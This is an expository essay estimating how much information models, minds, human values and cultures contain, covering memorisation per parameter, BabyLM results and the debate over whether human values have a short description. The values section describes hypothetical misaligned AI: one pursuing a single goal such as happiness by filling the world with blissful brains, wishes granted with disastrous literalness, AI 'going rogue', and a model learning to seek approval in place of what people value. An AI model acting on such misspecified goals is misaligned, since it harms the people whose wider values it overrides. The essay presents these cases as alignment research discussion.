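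*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits. If a trained model could encode a sequence in 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter across models of different shapes. Their overall estimate for models of this type is 3.6 bits per parameter.

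Later measurements vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method, but its networks had to memorise random labels. They stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied small sets of parameters added to already trained models, and reports a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter for one model.

| What the networks memorised | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
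|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| Invented biographies | 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| Random sequences | 16-bit parameters | 3.51 |
| Random sequences | 32-bit parameters | 3.83 |
| Random labels | Two ways of fitting the results | 0.78 to 0.83 |
| Random sequences, in added parameters | Short training | At least 2.00 |

All these figures measure how much information a network absorbed. A strict upper bound requires the number of bits needed to store the network itself. That is 16 bits per parameter for a typical file, or 8 for the biography models, which lost nothing when rounded to that precision. Morris and colleagues note that some language models stay useful at fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Their figure of 3.6 is therefore a reasonable value of *b* for a rough estimate, but not a guaranteed limit.

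### A billion parameters and an encyclopedia

A model with a billion parameters can store 450 MB at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 250 MB at 2 bits. The larger figure is about 300 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 1.5 MB for an English speaker's knowledge of the language, and nearly four times Landauer's estimate of 125 MB for everything an adult remembers. But it is only about a quarter of the 1.9 GB that English Wikipedia takes up after compression by Gemma, so the model could not store the whole encyclopedia word for word.

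A language model might hold much more of an encyclopedia's factual content than of its exact text, since the same facts can appear in many different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, at some 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model with 7 billion parameters could store that much at 2 bits per parameter. Their estimate works out to at most about 0.7 bits per word, compared with 3.4 bits per word for the exact text at Gemma's rate. They did not measure the 14 billion bits, so that number is much weaker evidence than their figure of 2 bits per parameter.

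*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a far higher estimate. Lu and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a database related to Wikipedia, after seeing each one 100 times. The size of "written knowledge" depends heavily on whether it includes every database entry or only what textbooks and articles explain.

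### What models learn from a child's share of words

Large models train on trillions of words, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts a five-year-old's experience of language at about 50 million words.

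The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score nearly 90%. In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Most of what it learned about grammar, as BLiMP measures it, therefore came from the first 10 million words.

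Knowledge of the world was much harder for small models to acquire than grammar. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some small models did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But most entries scored between 50% and 55% on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing gives 50%. They also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at pragmatics.

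The 2026 round added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese, as Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. When *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared, the best grammar scores in that category were 81% for English, 82% for Dutch and 79% for Chinese. The paper's own French model scored 86%. These scores show that the results are not peculiar to English, but they do not show which grammar is easiest to learn, because each language has its own test.

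BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, and models do worse on the constructions that nativists consider hardest to learn from experience. Bazin and colleagues report that small GPT-2 models barely beat chance at forming questions, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million. Other networks, trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children, failed to learn the rule behind Chomsky's example, "Is the man who is tall in the room?"

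Some researchers, including Piantadosi, have argued that language models refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin and colleagues reply that the BabyLM results do not support this, because models still need far more text than a child to do well on every test. They add that the results don't prove the argument is correct either, because a different kind of network, also without built-in grammar, might succeed where these failed.

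Even smaller models can write grammatical English about simple subjects. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models on TinyStories, a collection of short stories that larger models had written using words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Models had to be larger to keep a story consistent than to get the grammar right.

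### Whether the results fit the estimates for syntax and meaning

At 3.6 bits per parameter, 10 million parameters hold 36 million bits, or 4.5 MB. The version of GPT-BERT that Charpentier and colleagues trained on 10 million words had about 31 million parameters, which hold about 14 MB at the same rate. These totals cover spelling, vocabulary, grammar and any facts the models learned.

The training text gives another upper bound. Anyone with the text and the training program could rebuild the model, so the model can't contain much more information than the two combined. Ten million words contain about 60 million characters. A good compressor with no built-in knowledge of English can store these at 2 bits per character, which comes to 15 MB. Both methods therefore give a limit of roughly 15 MB for a model that scores 81% on BLiMP.

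These results are compatible with Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 697 bits for syntax, but they don't test it, because fifteen megabytes is over 170,000 times as much and the parameters that store grammar also store words. The order in which abilities appear is more useful evidence. Small models learn to use common grammar reliably long before they learn much about the world, as one would expect if syntax takes far fewer bits than meaning. But their failure with questions shows that a short rule can still be hard to find in the data.

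The evidence on meaning is more direct. Language models represent each word by a list of numbers, much like the semantic space that Mollica and Piantadosi imagined. With 40,000 words and 300 numbers each, that makes 12 million parameters. At the measured capacities of 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold between 10 and 43 million bits, or 1.2 to 5.4 MB. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess of 12 million bits and upper bound of 40 million both fall within this range.

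That agreement is partly built in, because they took their 300 dimensions from models of this kind. A model also stores much of its information about turkeys or accordions in its other layers, so the list is only part of its vocabulary. The measurements do give some support to the guess of about one bit per dimension, which is near the low end of what a parameter can hold.

### Redundant networks and missing experience

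An upper bound based on a trained network's size can be far too high. A network with a million parameters may learn to add numbers, although a program for addition takes only a few hundred bits. Measurements of capacity also show that much of the space in the parameters goes unused. When Morris and colleagues doubled the size of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits, the amount their models could memorise rose by only 9%.

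The same problem arises with the TinyStories models, for which Eldan and Li started from a list of about 1,500 basic words. At 300 bits each, the meanings of those words would take 450,000 bits, or 56 KB, which is an eightieth of the 4.5 MB that the models could hold. We can't tell from the models' size whether 300 bits is too low for what a storyteller has to know about a word or most of the capacity was unnecessary.

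Text also leaves out much of what people know. Few people write down how a friend's voice changes when the friend is annoyed, or what everyone in a room can see. A child learns words along with sights, sounds and other people's reactions, while most BabyLM models get only the words. The models' low scores on everyday knowledge may therefore be due as much to missing experience as to limited capacity. For the same reason, a bound based on a text model applies only to what that model can do, and recognising faces or accents as well would take more bits.

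### Whether parameters are the right unit

A more basic objection is that the number of parameters has no fixed relation to how much a network has learned. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. Its network is large, but the rules of the game and the training program determine it, and both are short. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, yet it seems wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

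Epiplexity is a proposed measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among the models that the observer could run. The total description includes both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Like sophistication, epiplexity is low for both random noise and highly repetitive text.

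Researchers can estimate how much a network has learned from how its predictions improve during training. Suppose a network reads 10 billion characters and, on average, uses 0.1 bits more to encode each one than it will at the end of training. The excess is a billion bits, or 125 MB, which is a rough estimate of what the network learned from the text. The estimate doesn't use the number of parameters, so adding unused parameters need not change it.

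*Language Modeling Is Compression* explains that, when measuring the size of compressed text, one can count the size of the training program instead of the model's parameters. The sender and the recipient start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a passage using the network's current predictions, the recipient decodes it, and both train their networks on it before moving to the next. By the end, the recipient has the trained model without having received any of its parameters. The early passages take more bits because the network still predicts badly, and those extra bits are what it takes to transmit the model's knowledge.

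Epiplexity has its own drawback, since it depends on the learner and on how much computing the learner can do. A network that learns slowly will show a large excess even if a better learner could have found the same patterns sooner. Parameter counts are cruder but easier to check, and for small models they give a usable upper bound.

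## Whether human values have a short description

The estimates so far cover what people know, remember and inherit, but none separates out what people value. A reasoner could learn a great deal about human biology and language and still not know which outcomes people would welcome. Complexity of value is the thesis that what humans care about has no short complete description. Nobody has measured how many bits such a description would take, so the two sides argue only about whether it is likely to be long. They disagree largely because people mean different things by a description of human values.

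### The thesis

The complexity of value thesis comes from Yudkowsky, who also proposed the failed 25 MB bound on the genome. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states it for an AI that has to do the right thing without looking at humans again once it is finished. The AI's goals would have to contain a lot of data, and an AI with a simple goal would do badly by human standards. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If that is true, intelligence alone won't make an AI good, but a good goal might still be easy to write down, which the complexity thesis denies.

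Arbital illustrates this with a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. An AI that pursued only one of these could abandon the others, even those that seem to be only a means to it. For example, a little more freedom often makes people happier, so an AI that cared only about happiness might promote freedom if it had little power. With great power, it could create more happiness by producing a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness, none of which would need to be free.

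Frankena's list has about 600 characters, so at one bit per character it takes about 600 bits to send to someone who reads English. But that reader already knows what friendship is and can tell it from flattery. Arbital's claim that the list would not fit into a page of computer code refers to code for a machine that lacks this knowledge.

Arbital contrasts values with learning facts, which may need only two principles: prefer simple hypotheses, and prefer those that fit the evidence. Evolution selected people for finding fruit and avoiding snakes, and the same abilities later let them discover general relativity. If values have no such simple core, an AI that answers many moral problems well may still go wrong on a new kind.

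Arbital also gives a counting argument that attempts to reduce all values to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's principle of pleasure, will probably fail, because most strings have no shorter description. However, this applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not random. Arbital's 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness is only a hypothetical example.

### Evolution, wishes and fragility

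Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why evolution left people with many goals. Natural selection favours genes only for how many copies of themselves they leave. An animal that wanted only to spread its genes would never invent condoms, but it would have to work out when to eat and whom to help, which takes abstract reasoning that no animal could do until very recently. Brains learned from rewards long before they could plan. An animal that enjoys apples in autumn will put on fat, survive the winter and breed in spring, without foreseeing any of this. Evolution can't redesign a whole brain at once, so the old rewards stayed when human ancestors became able to plan, and they used planning to get what they already found rewarding.

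This is a good reason to expect more than one basic drive, but it doesn't show that the drives take many bits to describe. Yudkowsky writes of "a thousand shards of desire". If there were literally a thousand and each took 100 bits, together they would take about 12 KB.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. The user's mother is inside a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user shows it her photograph and sets it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

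Even if the user forbids explosions, the woman being rescued might fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares whether she gets burned, whether the rescue terrifies her and, to a lesser degree, whether the family dog dies. Yudkowsky asks whether saving her would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether the answer changes if she has 18 months to live. He concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality. The Kolmogorov complexity of a person's judgements must be finite because the brain is finite, but he argues that it is not small.

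The story shows that a short goal can easily leave out something important, and that adding exceptions one by one could go on almost forever. It doesn't show that the right goal is long. Yudkowsky compares adding exceptions to teaching a machine arithmetic by listing sums, such as fifteen plus fifteen equals thirty. A short program for addition can replace that list, but people disagree about whether anything similarly short could replace a list of moral judgements.

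In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky added that leaving out even one part of human values could ruin the result. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% like your friend. An AI with every human value except the love of novelty might have everyone repeat a single best experience forever. Arbital gives the example of an AI that understands everything about a good life except that the person living it must be conscious.

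If human values are fragile, a description of them has to be exact, but it doesn't have to be long. A ten-digit phone number contains only about 33 bits, yet one wrong digit makes it useless. The examples of fragility also assume that the AI has enough power to shape the whole future and no other reason to hold back. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on whether an AI rejects opportunities to go rogue, and that its motives for rejecting them need not be especially human. A description of such motives could be much shorter than a description of everything people value, though it would still have to specify what counts as going rogue.

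### Three things to measure

A "description of human values" could mean any of the following, and their sizes may differ enormously:

- The generator is the program that grows values in a developing person. It consists of innate drives and innate ways of learning.
- The finished values are what people end up caring about, written out for someone who knows nothing about them.
- The pointer is the information needed to pick out human values for someone whose model of the world already contains people.

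*Thou Art Godshatter* is mainly about what produces human values. The Outcome Pump, the imaginary wish-granting machine in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, would need a description of the finished values, because it contains no information about what a mother is, let alone why someone would want theirs kept safe. An AI that has read millions of books might need only a short description that identifies those values within what it has already learned.

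If *V* is a person's finished values, *G* the generator, and *E* everything that upbringing, culture and chance contributed, then for a decoder that already knows how people grow and learn,

*K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(*G*) + *K*(*E*) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant. A small generator can therefore produce values with a long description, as long as the rest comes from the person's surroundings. The size of the pointer is *K*(*V*|*W*), where *W* is a model of the world. It can be tiny even if *K*(*V*) is huge, because *W* may already contain nearly everything in *V*.

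According to Arbital, a Turing machine (a very simple theoretical computer) with only 100 states might be able to simulate the evolution of one intelligent species after another until it produced one much like humans, then read off what that species values. With two symbols, such a machine takes only about 1,700 bits to write down. But it would need an impossible amount of computing, and Arbital adds that it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species along the way. Arbital therefore limits its thesis to methods that people could acceptably use in practice. Under that limit, values could count as complex even if their Kolmogorov complexity were very low.

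The thesis does not cover "meta" solutions. In the comments, its author explains that these include an AI that learns values from examples and asks about unclear cases. So the thesis rules out a short list of goals but leaves open whether a short pointer to human values would work.

### What the genome can specify

The genome limits how much information the innate generator of human values can contain. Innate drives presumably account for only a small part of the 55 to 85 MB of DNA that natural selection detectably preserves.

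Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, guessed that the innate reward circuits that help generate our values would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. He made this guess in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. He imagined someone who likes a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things. There can't be a gene for each of these. Genes may affect the person's taste for chocolate and sense of beauty, but experiences, such as a first kiss beside the river, would also shape what they like.

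If a line has 40 characters at one bit each, 1,000 to 10,000 lines come to 5 to 50 KB, a million lines to 5 MB, and a billion to 5 GB. The last figure is implausible because it is 40 times Landauer's estimate of an adult's memory and exceeds the 3 GB lifetime ceiling based on Zheng and Meister's rate.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, gave a reason in 2022 to think that the innate drives are fairly crude. To make people afraid of death, the genome might connect the neurons that represent death to a fear circuit. But people have to learn the concept of death, and the neurons that represent it probably differ from one brain to the next, so the genome can't specify in advance which ones to connect. Engineers have the same problem with artificial neural networks, since they can't tell before training which part of a network will represent trees.

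The genome can connect circuits to the senses, whose wiring is more predictable. For example, it could make babies' faces rewarding through a simple detector linked to the eyes. But if Turner is right, the genome can't directly specify a circuit that responds whenever someone thinks about their family, their status or cheating on a partner.

Turner argued that people born blind develop a very different layout of brain areas, in answer to the possible objection that concepts tend to form in the same places relative to one another. If caring about others depended on a circuit that relied on the concept of a person forming in one fixed place, people born blind would lack whatever that circuit contributes.

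Miller objects that evolution never has to find a concept in the brain, because genetic differences produce slightly different brains and selection keeps the ones that work, as it did with hearts and retinas. Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replies that selection can only choose among possible mechanisms, and that the argument is about which mechanisms are possible. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out less direct mechanisms. For example, the genome might encode a few rough examples of a tree and attach a drive to whichever cells respond to them most strongly.

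Turner himself has become less confident in his argument. In August 2022 he put the chance that the genome can access several such concepts at 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024, after researchers found a way to control which parts of an artificial neural network learn which things. The preference for faces in monkeys that had never seen one fits his original argument well, since it was coarse and relied on vision. But it is hard to tell from such cases how elaborate an innate drive could be.

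Miller also points to evidence that values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation between people. Pope, whose theory Miller was criticising, guessed that the share was about half. A trait can be highly heritable whether it takes ten bits or ten million to describe, so heritability doesn't measure the size of the generator. Values can also be heritable without people being born with them. Byrnes imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She won't hold those ideas as a child if nobody around her does, but she may adopt them when she meets them later. Heritability can therefore rise with age even if people learn the ideas.

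Learning and culture must supply whatever the generator leaves out. According to Miller, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out in the late 1980s that the genome can leave out anything a child's surroundings will reliably provide. A child may need an innate wish for approval, for example, but can learn from other people what they approve of.

Adding the information in genes and memories gives a rough upper bound on the information in one adult's values. The high estimate for preserved DNA is 85 MB and Landauer's estimate for memory is 125 MB, for a total of 210 MB. This assumes a decoder that knows how people develop, and it leaves out habits that Landauer's tests could not detect and any lasting effects of chance on the brain. But most of the 210 MB describes other things, such as livers, faces and the plots of films, so the values themselves probably take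 up much less.

### Which values would survive reflection

The evolutionary argument concerns the drives people have now. Wei Dai, who rewrote Yudkowsky's simulation of natural selection, objected in 2011 that people might not endorse all these drives if they thought about them carefully. If "values" means what someone would still hold after long reflection, much of the complexity could turn out to belong to people's behaviour rather than their values.

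Dai used the example of boredom, which people feel but sometimes wish they didn't. Dai saw no clear reason to turn this emotion into a goal, but a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over still seemed unattractive. Dai traced this reaction to a dislike of anything that looks too easy, which might come from wanting to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge. That did not seem to Dai like a good basis for deciding the future.

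Others replied that they would certainly keep their sympathy for other people and their wish for variety. One pointed out that the result of reflection depends on where a person starts. Someone determined to protect complicated values will probably keep them, while someone who suspects that values should be simple may discard them. Dai agreed, and concluded that people of the second kind could end up with quite simple values.

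Another reply was that a brain holds so much information that a simple summary of its values would be as astonishing as all the air in a room gathering in one corner. But not everything in a brain is a value. As Dai noted, the random swearing of some people with Tourette syndrome isn't part of what they care about. Anyone making this argument would have to show that much of the brain's complexity is relevant to values, even for people who would reject that complexity.

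A stronger reply was that even theories that look simple leave a lot to settle. If an AI is to produce as much pleasure as possible, someone has to decide which physical processes count as pleasure, and whether a program feels ten times as much if it stores a number ten times as large. They also have to decide whether two identical copies of a mind count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and how to compare infinite worlds. Dai accepted that this might show that nobody could write down the right values by hand. But choosing between a total and an average takes only one bit, and most of the difficulty is in defining pleasure for a machine in purely physical terms.

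Dai's objection exposes a gap in the evolutionary argument, because people with complicated drives could still have simple values after reflection. The objection doesn't show that those values are simple, and Dai didn't claim that it did.

In an earlier essay, Dai also distinguished complex values from complex outcomes. Suppose an alien has all the values of an ordinary person, plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter that feels pleasure. As long as this is impossible, the alien will behave much like anyone else. If it gains enough power, it will make the universe almost uniform, even though its values are at least as complex as a human's. Dai thought that something similar could happen with people, because anyone with a galaxy's resources could easily satisfy most human wishes. The few wishes that can always use more resources would then shape most of the future.

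The reverse can also happen, at least in appearance. Filling a universe with any one thing would take starships, power stations and a great deal of engineering, even if the goal itself were simple. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, though, a short program can search a set of possible outcomes for the best one, so if there is a single best outcome,

*K*(best outcome) ≤ *K*(values) + *K*(set of possible outcomes) + *c*.

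The best outcome can therefore be much simpler than the values, and it can be more complex than them by at most about the length of a description of the possibilities. So the complexity of a society is poor evidence of how complex its members' values are.

### Language models and the Barnett debate

Language models have changed the argument because they can answer many moral questions without anyone having written down the rules. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) considered what this meant for the long-standing argument by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that making AI share human values would be very hard. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected a very intelligent AI to understand human values, but he thought its researchers had also expected it to be hard to write an explicit function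 that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

Barnett argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, was already close to being such a function. It usually did what users meant, and it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. Since people could read its answers, they could build its judgement into other systems. On this view, complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values from data, because nobody can program them directly.

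In the replies, a reader restated this in terms of bits. A program that calls GPT and asks it what's good is very short, so pointing to human values now takes very little information. Barnett considered this a reasonably accurate summary. A critic replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone would be slow and know nothing about the situation, while a language model could work inside the AI and use all of the AI's information.

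Both instructions are short because the recipient can consult something that already holds the values. Each instruction is a pointer to the values, so its length doesn't show how large the finished values are. The disagreement is about whether a pointer is enough.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was making it want those things, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about what an AI would need to value, not what it could understand. Barnett had already denied attributing to him the view that prediction would be hard. He claimed instead that MIRI had presented both writing the function and making an AI care about it as difficult. As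 evidence he cited a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares used the example of the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room because the order leaves out other things he cares about.

Another comment in the discussion put the question in terms of conditional complexity. Once an AI has a good model of the world, the relevant measure is the length of each possible goal's description given that model. "Do what people value" may be short, but "do whatever makes people approve" may be just as short. If the two goals lead to the same behaviour during training, the training data can't supply even the one bit needed to choose between them.

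Human behaviour is similarly ambiguous. Someone who keeps losing at chess could be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. The moves alone fit both explanations. To choose between them, an observer needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals, and the pointer has to include that assumption.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, went further and argued that GPT-4's ethical behaviour was probably genuine. He found it more plausible that the model's training had generalised as one would expect from a person than that the model was only imitating morality. Some participants in the earlier discussion asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Others accepted that current models cared to some extent, but doubted that this would last under much greater pressure. One said he would be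 more optimistic if users could no longer trick models into breaking their rules.

By 2026 far more capable models had replaced GPT-4, and people routinely gave them long tasks in plain English. This supports Barnett's prediction that they would not fail like Mickey's broom. It doesn't settle MIRI's main concern, which was whether a system much more powerful than its users would still do what they want. But knowing people's values is enough for a reasoner that only needs to understand people, and both sides agree that a capable AI can learn those values.

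The success of language models also gives an upper bound on how much information moral judgement takes, though a very loose one, because most of a model's contents concern other things. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need to have fewer than about 470 million parameters to give a tighter bound than the 210 MB from genes and memories. Nobody has shown that a model that small can judge everyday moral cases as well as a person. The small models in the BabyLM challenge did little better than chance on everyday knowledge, which makes it seem less likely that one could.

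### Fitting preferences with few numbers

The size of a pointer is easier to estimate, because engineers regularly adjust trained language models to fit human preferences. A comment on Barnett's essay cites *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI. The researchers took a model already trained on a large amount of text and used about 65,000 comparisons to train it to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the total is at most about 8 KB. The model's other knowledge about good summaries came from its earlier training.

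Adjusting a model to one person can take far less information. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described each user's preferences as a weighted mixture of a few scoring functions that all users share. About ten answers from a new user were enough to estimate the weights. If each answer is a choice between two responses, the answers contain at most about ten bits. But the scoring functions came from many other people's choices and a large language model.

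Companies also describe the conduct they want in ordinary language. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution of more than 20,000 words for its model Claude. At six characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 15 KB. The document describes how an AI should behave rather than what people value, and Anthropic still has to train the model to follow it. Still, its length suggests how much Anthropic thought it needed to explain to a model that already had a lot of information about people.

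Psychologists have found that a few numbers also capture many of the differences between people's values. Shalom Schwartz (1992) asked people in 20 countries to rate 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and obedience, as guiding principles in their lives. He grouped the answers into ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence. These form a circle in which neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict. Two dimensions, openness to change versus conservation and self-enhancement versus concern for others, describe most of the pattern.

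The original survey had nine ratings for each of 56 values, so one person's answers contain at most 178 bits. Ten scores on the same scale contain at most 32 bits. Specifying a position on the two dimensions to within a hundredth of each one's range takes about 13 bits.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment whose results appeared in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The scenarios varied in nine factors, including the number of people on each side, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. Specifying a weight for each factor to within a thousandth takes about 90 bits.

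| What the numbers describe | Approximate size | What the recipient must already have |
|---|---|---|
| One user's answers in Shenfeld's method | At most 10 bits | Scoring functions learned from other people |
| A person's scores on Schwartz's ten values | At most 32 bits | The meaning of each value |
| Weights for the Moral Machine's nine factors | 90 bits | The ability to recognise each factor |
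| Preferences between summaries | At most 65,000 bits (8 KB) | A trained language model |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | 120,000 bits (15 KB) | A trained language model |

Each of these figures is the size of a pointer, which identifies values only for someone who already understands them, and most of the figures cover only a narrow part of what people value. A reasoner who had never met human beings could not use Schwartz's 32 bits without knowing what security and benevolence mean to people. The scores also measure only differences in people's priorities, so values that everyone shares hardly affect the scores.

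## Culture and institutions: what no single person stores

A society depends on knowledge that none of its members holds in full. A hospital needs surgeons, pharmacists, electricians and accountants, and none of them could do all the others' jobs. Estimates of the size of culture run from a few kilobytes for an island's fishing gear to billions of terabytes for the world's data storage. Yet when researchers compare whole societies, a single score accounts for most of the variation they measured. Both findings can be true because describing how societies differ can take far less information than describing what they contain.

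### Knowledge divided among people

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because it exists only in scattered, incomplete pieces. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is about to sail half-empty. Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, the price of tin rises and buyers use less of it, even if they never learn why. The price carries only a few bits, but that is enough because each buyer already knows where tin is easiest to replace.

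Knowledge about half-empty ships soon goes out of date, and an outsider could understand people without it. Skills last longer, and people divide those up too. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016) that inventions come mostly from people combining what they have learned from one another, so the rate of invention depends on how many people are in contact and how accurately they learn. In an earlier experiment, Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had people pass on skills such as image editing through ten generations of participants. By the end, participants who could learn from five predecessors did much better than those who could learn from only one.

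A community can hold more information than any one member remembers. If a town has 10,000 people who each remember 125 MB, as Landauer estimated, and 1% of each memory (an illustrative figure) is useful knowledge that nobody else in town has, this specialized knowledge totals 12.5 GB, or 100 times what one person remembers. The rest of each memory adds much less than its size suggests, because knowledge that everyone shares, such as the local language, counts only once.

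### Tools and laws

In the 1970s the anthropologist Wendell Oswalt measured technology by counting the parts of the tools that small societies used to get food. A digging stick has one part and a harpoon has several. He counted 15 parts in 11 kinds of tool among Aboriginal Tasmanians, and 202 parts in 33 kinds among the Angmagsalik of eastern Greenland.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) used a similar method for fishing gear in ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people in their data, had 13 kinds of tool, averaging 3.2 parts each. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, averaging 6.6 parts. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool, as the collective brain theory predicts. But ten societies is a small sample. Mark Collard and colleagues also found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population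 did.

Hawaii's 71 kinds of tool have about 470 parts in total. If describing each part's material, shape and attachment takes 100 bits, the whole set takes 47,000 bits, or about 6 KB. That describes the objects but not how to make a strong cord or where fish gather in each season, which might take many more bits.

Laws are easier to measure because they are already text. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues (2020) studied the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. The American statutes grew by about half, to roughly 20 million words. In both countries, the main cause of growth was the expansion of the welfare state and the taxes that support it. At six characters per word and one bit per character, 20 million words come to 15 MB, ten times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for an English speaker's knowledge of the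 language.

An adult's memory might have room for 15 MB of law, but nobody learns it all. That total leaves out regulations, court decisions and officials' unwritten habits, all of which affect what the law means in practice. But statutes repeat a lot of standard wording, so they may contain less than one bit per character.

### Libraries and hard disks

Smith estimated that the books in the world's libraries hold 10¹³ bits, or 1.25 TB. That looks too low, because Smith allowed 10⁷ bits per book, which covers only a million books, and Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed. At 10⁷ bits each, those would take about 160 TB. At half a million characters per book and one bit per character, they would take 8 TB, which is 64,000 times Landauer's estimate for one adult's memory.

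Even the 8 TB contains a lot of repetition. Thousands of textbooks explain the same algebra, and a reader who has finished one learns little new from the next. All the books together therefore contain less knowledge than their combined size suggests, though nobody knows how much less.

The largest figures are for data storage of every kind. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated that humanity could store 2.9 × 10²⁰ bytes in 2007, or 290 exabytes, assuming the best available compression. (An exabyte is a million terabytes.) *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised the 2007 figure to 309 exabytes, compared with 2.6 exabytes in 1986. The estimates cover 60 types of technology, including paper, vinyl records and X-ray films as well as hard disks. The research firm IDC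 put the world's storage capacity at 6,700 exabytes in 2020, but this figure makes no allowance for compression, so it is not directly comparable.

The 2007 figure is almost 40 million times the 8 TB for books, but it measures capacity. Hilbert and López had no reliable data on how full the world's disks were, so they counted empty space too.

Much of the space that people do use holds copies. Hilbert and López compare their work with that of Lyman and colleagues, who tried to count only original information and estimated that television stations made 31 million hours of original programmes in 2002, which would take up 69,000 TB. By Hilbert and López's count, the world's television sets displayed 1.1 billion TB in 2000, about 16,000 times as much, mostly because many sets showed the same programmes.

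Hilbert and López also point out that the DNA in one person's 60 trillion cells holds about 10²² bytes, more than all the world's storage devices could hold in 2007. Nearly all of that is copies of the same 0.75 GB genome.

Originality is hard to define. Hilbert and López ask whether a rock song is new if it only rearranges familiar chords, and whether a reordered playlist is new information. They decided not to separate originals from copies, partly because a copy can be useful to whoever keeps it. That is reasonable for measuring technology, but an outsider who wants to understand people needs only one copy of each song.

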